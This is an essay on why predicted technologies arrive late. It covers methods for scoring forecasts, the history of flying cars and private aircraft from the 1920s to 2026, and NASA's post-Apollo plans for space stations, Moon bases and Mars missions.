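# Why Predicted Technologies Arrive Late: Flying Cars, Space Travel and the Record of Technology Forecasts

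## What a technology forecast claims and how it is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which new machines and methods will come into use, and when. Engineers, officials, journalists and company founders do it, and some people have done it professionally since the 1960s. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote a long-range forecasting study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1964, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. Over the past century, many informed people have expected family aircraft, Moon bases and crewed flights to Mars within a few decades. Inventors have built flying cars, but almost nobody owns one. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, but nobody has landed there since, and nobody has gone to Mars.

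Arguments from the record of technology forecasts are usually loose. Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that writers defend or dismiss long-range forecasting by listing a few old predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly. To do better, we need to take a large number of old forecasts and decide which came true and by how many years the others missed, using a rule fixed beforehand, and the results depend a good deal on that rule.

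### Demonstration, availability and adoption

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Carie Mullins (2018) checked several hundred old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and used flying cars to explain what counts as coming true. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as realized, because people had developed them by then (American regulators certified one, the Aerocar, in the 1950s). A forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010 could easily have sounded like the same prediction to a listener in 1990, but it did not come true, and flying cars are still not commonplace.

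A technology forecast can refer to demonstration, availability or adoption. *Demonstration* is the first time the technology works, in a prototype or a single mission. *Availability* comes when regulators have approved it and paying customers can buy or use it. *Adoption* is the share of possible users who use it regularly. "We will have flying cars by 2010" is true if it means demonstration but false if it means adoption. "People will travel to the Moon by 1970" is similarly ambiguous, because two astronauts walked there in July 1969 but no paying passenger has ever been able to go.

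Technologies also fail at each stage for different reasons. A demonstration needs the physics and engineering to work once. Selling the technology also requires a factory, a price and usually a regulator's consent, and adoption requires many people to want it more than whatever they use now. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and company founder, uses the stages to estimate roughly how far off a technology is, in a passage that appears in *The Possible and the Practical* (2018). If nobody has shown it in the laboratory, Brooks considers it a long way off, even if the physics suggests it will work. If only prototypes exist, it is still distant. If companies have deployed versions at scale and the remaining improvements are gradual, it may come fairly soon, though a product that no one wants "will languish in the warehouse".

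Brooks applies this to his own predictions by giving each stage its own date. He made the list in January 2018 and reviewed it in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He predicts that a rich American will be able to buy a flying car no earlier than 2036, and that flying cars will make up 0.01% of American cars no earlier than 2042 and 0.1% no earlier than 2050. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he predicts a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Separating expensive from affordable products is useful because a machine that only a few hundred people can afford is available only in a limited sense.

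Even a prediction carefully divided into stages can be scored wrongly if its words change meaning. In 2018 Brooks used "flying car" to mean a vehicle that drives on roads and also flies. By 2026 people were using the phrase for electric multi-rotor aircraft that have no wheels and cannot move on the ground. The head of one company told Brooks that it had sold six single-seaters at four million dollars each. Counting those sales as the arrival of the flying car would score a different prediction from the one Brooks made.

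### Forecasts, plans, target dates and visions

The sentence "there will be people on Mars by 2030" is a forecast when an outside analyst writes it. It describes a plan when it comes from a space agency with a budget, a design and a launch schedule, and it sets a target date when the head of a rocket company says it to the people who have to build the rocket. Without the year, it expresses a vision. If no one is on Mars in 2030, the three speakers should be criticized on different grounds.

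Business forecasters make a similar distinction. In OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos define forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available. Goals are what you would like to happen, and planning is working out the actions needed to make the forecast match the goal. They add that people often set goals without a plan for reaching them or a forecast of whether they are realistic.

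People fault a failed forecast for being inaccurate, or the forecaster for ignoring evidence. A plan may fail because of poor work, but its owner may also have run out of money or decided to do something else. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NASA* (2026) that NASA had made big changes to future missions in Artemis, its Moon programme, and had paused some related projects, though most of its major projects had stayed within their cost and schedule targets. An outsider who had forecast a Moon landing from the old Artemis plan could be wrong now without having misjudged any engineering.

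A *target date* is a date announced by the people who intend to deliver something. It serves purposes besides accuracy, such as hurrying staff along. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, said he tries to pick the most aggressive deadline that has a 50% chance of being met, "which means that it'll be late half the time". He said he does this because work expands to fill whatever schedule it gets. If he does set dates this way, a missed one is unsurprising, and the date is not the year by which the thing will probably have arrived. His deadlines should then be met about as often as they are missed, and ten independent ones would all be missed only about once in a thousand tries. Deadlines at one company can be missed for the same reasons, so a run of misses is weaker evidence against the 50% than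 that figure implies, but a long enough run would still be evidence against it.

Visions are harder to score. In the same conversation, Musk talked about a mass driver on the Moon, a machine for throwing cargo into space, and said "I just want to see that thing in operation". He gave no date, so there is nothing to score. A vision can fairly be criticized only for being presented as a forecast or for being a bad goal.

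### From words to a score

Most old forecasts must be interpreted before anyone can score them, so Mullins kept a lexicon. In it, "soon" means within one to five years, and "on the market" means that customers can buy the technology. "Will", "should", "likely" and "probably" all count as saying that the event will happen. Mullins excluded statements with "may" or "could" as non-forecasts. A forecast for "in the 21st century" cannot be checked until 2099.

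Some forecasts are too vague to score even with the lexicon. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The second doesn't specify how accurate a "reliable" forecast must be. Another 1964 forecast said the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka seems to fit that description, but it entered service in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misread the forecast, since it would be odd to predict a weapon that had existed for two decades. Vague wording can make a forecaster look far too cautious when the real problem is that nobody can tell what was predicted.

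Once the event and its date are clear, the simplest measure is the *signed error*:

signed error = year the event happened − year forecast

If someone predicted a technology for 2000 and it came in 2012, the signed error is +12. If it came in 1997, the error is −3. A positive error means the technology came later than predicted, so the forecaster was too optimistic about speed. The average signed error shows which way a group of forecasters leans, but not how large their errors are, because errors of +10 and −10 average to zero. To measure size, Mullins ignores the sign and averages the absolute errors.

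Forecasts are often judged simply right or wrong, which requires a rule for how far off the date can be. Mullins allows 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 looked ten years ahead, so it succeeds if the event falls within three years of 2000, between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 gets nine years each way, from 1991 to 2009. Scaling the allowance is reasonable, since a three-year slip matters more in a ten-year forecast than in a thirty-year one, but the choice of 30% is a judgement call. Mullins estimates that a random guess would land inside the window 21% of the time, or 60% of the time if the allowance were 100%. Those estimates rest on assumptions about how guesses and events spread over a 59-year span, and Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find this baseline convincing.

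A forecast also fails if the event happens before the window opens. If someone in 1990 had predicted that flying cars would exist by 2010, the prediction would count as realized, because they did exist by then. It would also count as a failure, because the window ran from 2004 to 2016 and the first flying cars were built decades earlier. In ordinary speech, "by 2010" includes any earlier date, so a reader has to check which measure a success rate uses.

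Some forecasters state only one end of the range. Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year, and such a prediction can no longer be proved wrong once that year arrives without the event, even if the event never happens. Brooks recognises this problem. His 2018 list put the first people on Mars no earlier than 2032. He now calls his Mars dates "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as not wrong when those years arrive. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he had already considered recolouring predictions that passed this test but then went unfulfilled for years, to show that they had been too optimistic.

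### Calibration

None of these measures accounts for how sure the forecaster was. Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who gets half of a set of predictions right, which is a fine result if the forecaster gave each one a 50% chance but a poor one if the stated confidence was 90%. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and results. If a person is well calibrated, about 90% of the things they call 90% likely should happen.

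Open Philanthropy's staff assign probabilities to predictions about their own grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) compared these probabilities with how often the predictions came true, and found that they matched reasonably well across most of the range. Of the predictions that staff gave more than a 90% chance, only slightly more than half came true. That looks like serious overconfidence, but it is weak evidence because this group had only eight resolved predictions, while every other group had at least forty.

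A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Prieto imagines a market in which half of all stocks rise each month. Someone who says "50%" about every stock will be perfectly calibrated but no help to an investor. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, also rewards confidence in the right direction. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the predictions. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

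Neither measure can be applied to most historical technology forecasts because, as Muehlhauser found, the forecasters rarely gave a number for their confidence. "Likely" could have meant 55% or 95%.

### Forecasts that have not come due, or not come true

Prieto could score only 743 of 2,850 predictions. About half of the total had not yet come due, and staff had not yet scored another 487. Technology forecasting has a more awkward gap, because the predicted year has often passed without the event happening. Such *unresolved forecasts* have no final signed error, because the formula needs the year of the event. Only the minimum error is known, and it grows by one every year until the event happens.

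Here is an invented set of five forecasts, all from the year 2000, which somebody checks at the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted year | Year it happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 2009 | −1 |
| B | 2015 | 2015 | 0 |
| C | 2020 | 2021 | +1 |
| D | 2010 | not yet | at least +16 |
| E | 2012 | not yet | at least +14 |

If the checker leaves out D and E because they have no error to record, the average signed error is zero and the forecaster looks punctual. Including them at their minimum errors makes the average at least six years late, and it rises by 0.4 years for each year that both remain undelivered. With the 30% window, A, B and C all succeed, so the success rate is three out of three on the resolved forecasts but three out of five on the whole set. The median, the middle value when the errors are put in order, rises only from 0 to +1. That value is certain because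 D and E will be at the late end whenever they happen. Unlike a plain average, medians and success rates can therefore use unresolved forecasts.

The bias always makes forecasts look less late than they were, because the latest arrivals are the last to get a date. It is worse for recent forecasts. If someone predicted an event for 2024 and a checker looks at the end of 2025, the checker can record an error of at most one year late but could record one of ten years early. Mullins could calculate a signed error for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, so any average error from the study describes only those 236. Some of the other forecasts were of events that had not happened. For others, such as predictions that an existing state of affairs would continue, researchers followed a rule not to look for a date.

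Medical statisticians met this problem long ago, because patients are often still alive when a study ends. They call such cases right-censored. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 waiting times from a distribution with a true median of 25, then cut off observation at random points, which would leave about 31% of cases unfinished on average. Excluding the unfinished cases gave a median of 22. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each unfinished case among those still waiting until observation of it ends, and it gave a median of 25.09.

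The remedy assumes that every unfinished case will eventually finish. But patients in a study of relapse may die before relapsing, and a technology may be abandoned. Alligon and colleagues cite a comparison of relapse rates after stem-cell transplants, in which treating dead patients as merely unfinished put the five-year chance of relapse at 0.515 instead of the correct 0.316. In 2018, Brooks predicted that no regular Hyperloop service, which would send passengers through tubes at very high speed, would run between two cities before 2050. He marked that prediction as settled when the last of the Hyperloop companies went out of business. Counting Hyperloop as merely unfinished would make a forecast of a working system by 2025 look only a year or so late.

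## Flying cars and private aircraft since the 1920s

People predicted the family aircraft before the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. In 1897 one writer called the aeroplane the "horseless carriage of the next generation". In 1909 Alexander Graham Bell said the "aerial motor car" would arrive soon. According to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*, a history from the early 1980s, this seemed like common sense at the time because people had watched trolleys replace horsecars and cars replace bicycles within their lifetimes.

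A few rich people did fly to work. In 1913 Harold McCormick, heir to a harvesting-machine fortune, began commuting the 25 miles between his home and his Chicago office by flying boat. The flying boat cost $7,000, when a car cost about $500, already more than an average labourer earned in a year.

### Ford's flivver and the poor man's aeroplane

Newspapers wanted someone to do for aircraft what Henry Ford had done for cars, and in the summer of 1926 Ford announced a small aeroplane. People called it the "flying flivver", "flivver" being slang for a cheap car. It had only one seat, so it could not have carried a family, but crowds came to see it in Chicago and other cities. In 1928 Ford's friend Harry Brooks died when one crashed at Miami. Ford suspended production before the flivver became available to the public, and left the aircraft business two years later.

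Also in 1926, Popular Science predicted that a folding-wing machine built by the industrialist Sherman Fairchild would become "a serious competitor for space in the family garage", a forecast the magazine revisits in *What it would take for cars to actually fly*. The machine worked, and Fairchild flew golfing friends around Long Island in it, but it never became a family vehicle.

The US government tried next. In November 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, announced that the government would spend half a million dollars on a "poor man's airplane". It would have two or three seats and a metal body, and it would sell for $700, the price of a mid-range car and about $18,000 in today's money. Vidal had surveyed some 34,000 pilots, student fliers and mechanics and found them interested, but this was weak evidence of demand among the car drivers he also hoped to reach.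 Manufacturers thought the price was absurd, since the metal alone would cost $360. Then lawyers at the Public Works Administration, which was supposed to fund the project, objected that private planes were not public works.

Vidal's bureau could still buy aircraft for its own pilots, so he invited bids for 25 easy-to-fly "safety planes". Only one of the bids he opened in August 1934 came from a sizable manufacturer, and one bid was crudely handwritten on hotel stationery. Vidal ordered one prototype each from five bidders. Two of these, the Waterman and the Hammond, delighted reporters, and a man with no flying lessons took off in the Hammond and landed it several times. Both were slow, partly because Vidal had asked for such a wide view that the designers had to put the engine behind the cabin.

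The bureau also acquired an autogyro, a forerunner of the helicopter, that could drive on roads. In August 1936 a test pilot landed it in a small park in Washington, folded back the rotor and drove to the Commerce Department. Vidal got his demonstrations, but his campaign failed because no company ever offered the public a $700 aeroplane. He resigned in 1937.

### The boom of 1946

During the Second World War, predictions of private plane ownership began to include numbers. In one poll, as many as 85% of Air Force pilots planned to own a plane in peacetime, and in another survey 43.5% of professional and business people expected to. In 1945 a study by the *Saturday Evening Post* forecast between three and fifteen million personal planes after the war. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), the federal regulator, forecast between 400,000 and two million after ten years of peace.

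Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year. Macy's sold them on the fifth floor of its New York store. But sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948, and they never came close to the 1946 level through the early 1980s. A full decade of sales at the 1946 rate would have added only about 333,000 aircraft, fewer than the regulator's lowest figure. In the early 1980s the personal fleet was still under 100,000.

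This time the technology was available, with factories making planes and shops selling them, but few people adopted it. Household goods sold well in the same years, so a general slump cannot explain the fall. I would not put much weight on the polls, because people could say they expected to own a plane without committing to buy one.

### Hiller's helicopter and the Aerocar

In February 1951 the cover of *Popular Mechanics* showed a man in a hat and overcoat pushing a small helicopter into his suburban garage. The inventor, Stanley Hiller, said the two-seater was almost foolproof, and the magazine reported that nearly anyone could learn to fly it in two hours. Because of the Korean War, Hiller's whole output was going to the military. Civilian deliveries were to start "just as soon as circumstances permit", but they never did. The forecast failed on availability, since the helicopter already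 existed. It has no signed error because Hiller gave no year for civilian deliveries.

In 1946 Moulton Taylor, an engineer in Washington State, met Robert Fulton, whose Airphibian could leave its wings and tail at the airport and drive away. Federal regulators certified the Airphibian in 1950. Taylor thought owners should be able to take the wings along, so his Aerocar towed them in a trailer. It first flew in 1949, and regulators certified it in 1956.

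Smithsonian magazine's *Auto Pilots*, written in the mid-1990s, describes how close Taylor came to factory production. In 1961 the Dallas company Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to build 1,000 Aerocars at about $8,500 each (roughly $95,000 today) if Taylor could find 500 firm buyers. He collected 278 deposits of $1,000 in two weeks but did not get the other 222, and the deal collapsed. In 1970 the Ford Motor Company sent two executives to look at a later model, and one of them flew it and recommended taking the next step. Ford then lost interest because of the oil crisis and competition from Japanese cars. Taylor's company built six vehicles in all, according to Scientific American's *The Flying Car Will Finally Fly—and Drive*, from January 2013.

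The Aerocar was barely available, and a few customers bought one, including a radio station that used it for traffic reports. The 278 deposits for it are better evidence of demand than the wartime polls, since each buyer put down about $11,000 in today's money, but they are evidence of hundreds of customers rather than millions.

### Why a working machine did not sell

Weight is the oldest problem with flying cars. An aircraft has to lift everything it carries, and a road car has many parts that are useless in the air, such as bumpers, a drive train and exhaust equipment. Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer whom Popular Science interviewed, says that aircraft parts hardly affect a car's performance but car parts badly impair an aircraft's. Vidal's autogyro cruised at 25 miles per hour on the road, half the speed of an ordinary Ford. In the 1990s Ed Sweeney, who had learned to fly in an Aerocar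 and was designing a successor, expected it to weigh 2,840 pounds empty, when the standard for a light aircraft was about 2,000. American road rules for cars then had more than 700 requirements, and meeting them adds weight.

Designers can avoid some of the weight by leaving the wings behind or towing them, but then the owner has to do more work. Taylor could turn his car into a plane in three minutes on television, with tape marks on the floor to guide him. Sweeney said some of his conversions took 45 minutes, and he thought the public would want them to take no more than 30 seconds.

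Few people can afford a flying car, and prices have tended to rise as vehicles approach the market. In 2013 Scientific American gave an expected price of $300,000 for the Transition, a folding-wing aircraft from the Massachusetts company Terrafugia. By 2018 Smithsonian magazine's *So That's What Flying Cars Are For*, which included an interview with the founder, Carl Dietrich, gave the price as "close to but under half a million dollars". Mass production would lower the price, but a company needs many buyers before it can mass-produce. One engineer in the 1990s estimated $200,000 each at 1,000 orders a year and $120,000 at 10,000 a year, and even the lower figure was several times the price of a car. Buyers can instead keep an ordinary car and get a used light aircraft for about a tenth of the price of a new one. Flying cars also cost more to maintain than ordinary cars, because a mechanical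 fault that leaves a car at the roadside can make an aircraft crash.

Buyers also have to learn to fly. Fred Weick, a government engineer, spent years designing the Ercoupe, the plane Macy's sold, so that a driver could handle it. It resisted spins and had no rudder pedals. The pilot steered with a wheel, and the plane banked by itself. Beginners loved this, but if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground. The simplified controls disappeared, though Weick's spin resistance and landing gear became nearly universal. The easiest American licence that Scientific American described in 2013, the sport pilot certificate, still required 20 hours of training. The magazine concluded that flying cars would reach the masses only if they flew themselves, perhaps within 50 years.

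Bad weather stops private pilots far more often than drivers. A sport pilot must be able to see at least three miles and keep the ground in sight. A roadable aircraft has an advantage in bad weather because its owner can land and drive on. Dietrich said fear of getting stuck somewhere was one of the main reasons pilots left their planes on the ground. But this advantage appeals to people who already fly, and there are few of them.

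The Transition needs an ordinary runway, so most trips would involve driving to an airfield, converting, flying, converting back and driving again. If the two drives take 25 minutes in total and each conversion takes 15, the usual figure for the Aerocar, a trip takes 55 minutes plus the time in the air. If the aircraft cruises at 120 miles per hour and a car averages 50, a 60-mile journey takes 85 minutes by flying car and 72 by road, while a 200-mile journey takes 155 minutes by flying car and 240 by road. The flying car is faster only on journeys over about 80 miles, and most car journeys are much shorter than that.

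An aircraft that takes off vertically could operate without an airfield, but it makes noise wherever it lands. Noise is the most common reason the public resents light aircraft, according to Smithsonian magazine's 2018 article. Electric motors may reduce the noise less than people expect. Kurt Robinson, who then ran a large maker of light helicopters, told the magazine that rotors also make noise and that adding blades might not make an aircraft quieter.

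Private flying is also more dangerous than driving. In recent years the US National Transportation Safety Board has recorded roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of general aviation, meaning flying outside the airlines and the military. At an average of 150 miles per hour, 100,000 hours is 15 million miles, so the rate is between six and seven fatal accidents per 100 million miles. American road traffic has a little over one fatal crash per 100 million vehicle miles. Private flying is therefore roughly five or six times as dangerous per mile. Amateurs flying for pleasure have a higher fatal accident rate than this average, which includes business jets with professional crews.

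### Hall's case against regulators and lawyers

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written widely on nanotechnology, thinks most of these obstacles were solvable. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018, reissued by Stripe Press in 2021), he argues that the technology was workable by the middle of the twentieth century and that society stopped developing it.

The first cause Hall gives is regulation. Certifying a new aircraft takes years and costs a great deal, so manufacturers keep selling old designs, and aircraft never had the long run of cheap, gradually improving models that cars did. The second is liability law. From the 1960s, American courts made it easier to sue manufacturers over accidents, even in planes that were decades old, and manufacturers added the cost to the price of every new plane. The third is energy. Energy use had grown by about 7% a year for centuries, a trend Hall calls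 the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who described it. In the United States, energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth. Hall reviewed the technologies that mid-century science fiction promised and found that those needing a lot of energy mostly never arrived, while computing and communications beat expectations.

The decline of small-aircraft manufacturing after 1978 is the strongest evidence for Hall. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft that year and 928 in 1994. Cessna, the best-known maker of light planes, stopped building its piston-engined models in 1986 and blamed liability costs. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna started building them again.

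I think liability explains a good part of that collapse, but not the absence of the family aircraft. After the 1994 law, shipments recovered to a peak of only about 4,000 a year, in 2007. High interest rates, fuel prices and a large stock of cheap used planes also hurt sales in the 1980s. Even in 1978, a good year for private aviation, Americans bought more than 600 new cars for every new aircraft. Without any liability lawsuits after 1978, the industry would still have had to grow several hundredfold to make planes as common as cars.

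The dates also fit Hall's explanation poorly. Sales of family planes collapsed in 1947 and 1948, before the liability suits and long before energy use levelled off. The federal government had promoted private flying through the 1930s, and its regulators certified both the Airphibian and the Aerocar. Hall could answer that the 1946 boom was a fluke of demobilisation and that the industry then grew for thirty years. It did grow, but the growth was in planes for enthusiasts and businesses rather than families.

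Flying does use more energy than driving. Electrek (2023) reported that the Californian company Alef Aeronautics claimed a range of 200 miles on the road and 110 in the air for its electric flying car, so if both figures assume a full battery, flying takes nearly twice as much energy per mile. That difference isn't prohibitive, because fuel is only part of the expense of flying. A Robinson R44 helicopter cost about $209 an hour to run in 2018, including fuel, and even with free fuel the owner would still have to pay for the machine, maintenance and training. Causation could also run the other way in Hall's correlation between technologies that need a lot of energy and those that disappointed, since energy use would have been higher if people had bought flying cars.

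Other places provide a rough test of the regulation argument. American Heritage noted that many people in Alaska, Nevada, Montana and Wyoming own planes and fly them to work or to the shops. These states have the same federal aviation rules as New Jersey, but they also have long distances, few people and plenty of room to land. In São Paulo, rich residents use helicopters to avoid crime and traffic, and the city has one of the highest rates of helicopter use in the world. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, told Smithsonian magazine in 2018 that you still see only "dozens, scores per day" because helicopters are too expensive.

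No country has mass private flying, although their rules differ. This is only limited evidence that regulation is not the cause, because many countries model their aviation rules on American or European ones, and a manufacturer shut out of the American market may never sell enough aircraft to bring the price down. The European Union is hardly a laxer regulator than the United States. The Dutch company PAL-V got its EU production approval in September 2026, about 20 years after it began designing flying cars, according to *Dutch flying car finally cleared for take-off by 2028* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

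American rules also have gaps that a small company can use. According to an industry presentation to the Minnesota House of Representatives, a roadable aircraft with two or three wheels can count as a motorcycle on the ground and an experimental aircraft in the air, and Americans register more experimental aircraft each year than all certified general aviation types combined. I read the registration figures as partial support for Hall, since builders prefer to avoid certification. But certification alone can't explain why flying cars are so rare, because builders have had a way around it and hardly any have used it to build one.

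Hall's argument is strongest on details of design. American ultralight rules require no pilot's licence or airworthiness certificate, but they limit the machine to one seat and an empty weight of 254 pounds. Alef's first vehicle for customers weighs 254 pounds. Warwick, in *Alef's Flying Car Shows Its Drive-To-Flight Credentials*, reported that the company wanted to make its first deliveries in countries with higher limits. Without the American limit, Alef could presumably have built a heavier, more useful vehicle with some of a car's usual safety equipment. It would still have been expensive, and its owner would still have needed places to land.

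### Roadable aircraft in 2026

At least ten companies were working on flying cars in 2018. Their target dates have not been very accurate. The table uses each company's own date for starting sales or deliveries. The last column gives the minimum signed error if none of them delivers before the end of 2026.

| Vehicle | Target date | Announced price | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrafugia Transition | 2019 | under $500,000 | at least +8 |
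| AeroMobil | 2020 | over $1 million | at least +7 |
| Alef Model A | 2025 | $300,000 | at least +2 |
| Klein Vision AirCar | early 2026 | $800,000 to $1 million | at least +1 |

Terrafugia closed its American operation in 2021, so the Transition may never reach customers, which would make its forecast error infinite. The AirCar, from Slovakia, is a better aircraft than most of its rivals. It has fixed wings and is certified for both road and air, and Fortune (2025) put its development time at 35 years. New Atlas (2025) reported that customers would receive their AirCars in early 2026, but there is no public sign that any have. The AirCar's price comes from The Engineer's *Klein Vision unveils AirCar production prototype*.

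Alef has made progress while its dates have slipped. It began taking orders in October 2022, and in 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave it a special airworthiness certificate, which allows restricted testing and demonstrations. Electrify News' *Alef Aeronautics Receives FAA Certification to Fly "Model A" Car* called this the first legal approval in the United States for a vehicle that both drives and flies, which is wrong because the Airphibian and the Aerocar had full certification in the 1950s. The article also said that Alef expected to sell the Model A in 2025.

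In December 2025 Alef started building a lighter version, the Model A Ultralight. *California Firm Starts Building First Customer-Bound Flying Cars* (Daleo, 2025) reported that it would go to "only a few early customers" for testing under controlled conditions. *When will there be a flying car in your garage?* (Isidore, 2026) describes a vehicle with four wheels, eight propellers inside the body to lift it, and a top speed of about 55 miles per hour. It carries one person, who must weigh less than the vehicle, and has no airbags. Roger Connor, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, told Isidore that a hybrid of car and aircraft ends up as "a poor-performing aircraft and a poor-performing vehicle".

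Alef's chief executive, Jim Dukhovny, now plans to start selling in 2027, according to Thompson (2026), in *Company who made $300K flying car that soared over multiple Teslas*. By December 2026 the company had more than 3,600 pre-orders and had made over 2,000 flights, according to Compton (2026), in *'90% safety company'*. The billion dollars of pre-orders in Compton's headline is 3,600 multiplied by the $300,000 price. When orders opened, the ordinary deposit was $150 and the priority deposit $1,500. At those rates, customers have put down between about $0.5 million and $5.5 million in total, far less per person than Taylor's 278 buyers risked.

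Unlike Alef, PAL-V has production approval, granted in Europe, and can start building. Van der Ceelen (2026) reported in *PAL-V* in September that the first customers should get their vehicles within a year and a half. The company already had a flying prototype in 2013.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng has given up on building one machine that both drives and flies. Its "Land Aircraft Carrier" is a six-wheeled van with a two-seat aircraft stowed inside. According to 凤凰网's *小鹏"陆地航母"订单破7000台* (2026), it has more than 7,000 orders, deliveries should start in mid-2027, and the price should not exceed two million yuan, or roughly $280,000. The owner still needs a pilot's qualification, and regulators have not yet approved the aircraft. Separating the van from the aircraft solves the weight problem much as Fulton's Airphibian did, except that the van carries the aircraft with it. XPeng's vehicle would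 not satisfy Brooks's 2018 definition, because the van itself does not fly.

Tesla gave the most spectacular demonstration of the year, but I would give it the least weight. On 15 October 2026, at a SpaceX site in Texas, its new Roadster drove up a curved ramp, left it upside down, turned over in the air and landed on its wheels. In a second run it jumped over a row of parked vehicles. Ryan (2026) notes in *Tesla Roadster Takes Flight* that nobody was inside, that Tesla has not explained how the FAA would certify the car, and that the event did not show whether it can sustain flight. The Roadster covered less than the 120 feet of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903.

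The car gets its lift by releasing compressed air through ten nozzles from two tanks with a combined volume of about 600 litres. Tesla has not given the pressure, but at 700 times atmospheric pressure, as in hydrogen cars, the tanks would hold around 300 kilograms of air. If the air leaves the nozzles at about 650 metres per second, it could hold up a two-tonne car for roughly ten seconds. Propellers and wings produce lift far more efficiently because they push on the surrounding air, which the vehicle doesn't have to carry.

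The Roadster has repeatedly missed its dates even as a car. In 2017 Tesla promised deliveries in 2020, and Reuters' *Tesla's new Roadster turns in air with SpaceX thrusters* (2026) reports that production will now start in 2028. Lambert's *Tesla unveils Cyberfied new Roadster that can kickflip* (2026) reports that during 2026 Musk moved the unveiling from April to August and then to 1 October, and that it took place two weeks after that. Tesla is taking $250,000 deposits for a version with acceleration thrusters. It has announced no price for the single-seat, invitation-only "Rocket" version, which it describes as having a "full flight system".

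If Alef or PAL-V keeps to its current date, rich customers will soon be able to buy a flying car. If they include Americans, Brooks's prediction that this would not happen before 2036 will be wrong by eight or nine years. His prediction about adoption is much more likely to hold. Flying cars would have to number about 29,000 to make up 0.01% of American vehicles, and Alef's pre-orders would supply only an eighth of that even if every one became a sale to an American.

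## Human spaceflight after Apollo: the plans and what followed

Human spaceflight stalled at an earlier stage than flying cars, which inventors built but few people bought. Governments never built most of the machines that informed people expected. Those people had reason to expect them, because NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set that goal, and its leaders already had dates for what would come next.

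In February of that year President Richard Nixon had appointed the Space Task Group, chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, to advise him on what should follow Apollo. According to NASA's *President Nixon Establishes Space Task Group to Chart Post-Apollo Plans*, the agency's planners wanted a 12-person space station by 1975, a lunar base by 1976 and a reusable space shuttle by 1977. On 4 August, according to David Portree's history of Mars planning, *Humans to Mars*, Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the Saturn V Moon rocket, gave the group exact dates for a flight to Mars. For events that have not happened, the last column of the table gives the minimum signed error, assuming they do not happen before the end of 2026.

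| Planned in 1969 | Planned date | What happened | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-person space station | 1975 | International Space Station: first part in orbit 1998, first resident crew 2000 | +25 |
| Lunar base | 1976 | Not built | at least +51 |
| Space shuttle | 1977 | First flight April 1981 | +4 |
| Nuclear rocket stage in orbit | 1977 | Programme cancelled in 1973 | at least +50 |
| 100-person space station | 1980 | Not built | at least +47 |
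| Crew leaves for Mars | 12 November 1981 | Nobody has gone | at least +46 |
| Crew arrives at Mars | 9 August 1982 | Nobody has gone | at least +45 |
| 50-person Mars base | 1989 | Not built | at least +38 |

Only the shuttle came close to its date. The station's score is generous, since the International Space Station normally houses seven people rather than twelve. NASA did launch a small station, Skylab, in 1973, but it had approved that project before the 1969 plans, and only three crews lived there. The large minimum errors have the same weakness as the Hyperloop example, because the formula treats projects the United States dropped as merely late.

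### Von Braun's trip to Mars

Von Braun proposed sending two ships to Mars with six people in each. Each ship would be 270 feet long and weigh 800 tons when it left Earth orbit, three-quarters of it hydrogen. It would have three nuclear stages side by side, each using a reactor to heat hydrogen and expel it as exhaust. The outer two would push the ship towards Mars, then detach and return to Earth orbit for reuse, and the middle one would slow the ship down at Mars. Robot probes would bring up soil samples, and if these proved harmless, three men would land and stay for 30 to 60 days. A second lander would wait in orbit in case they needed rescuing. The crews would leave Mars in October 1982, swing past Venus to lose speed, and be back in Earth orbit on 14 August 1983.

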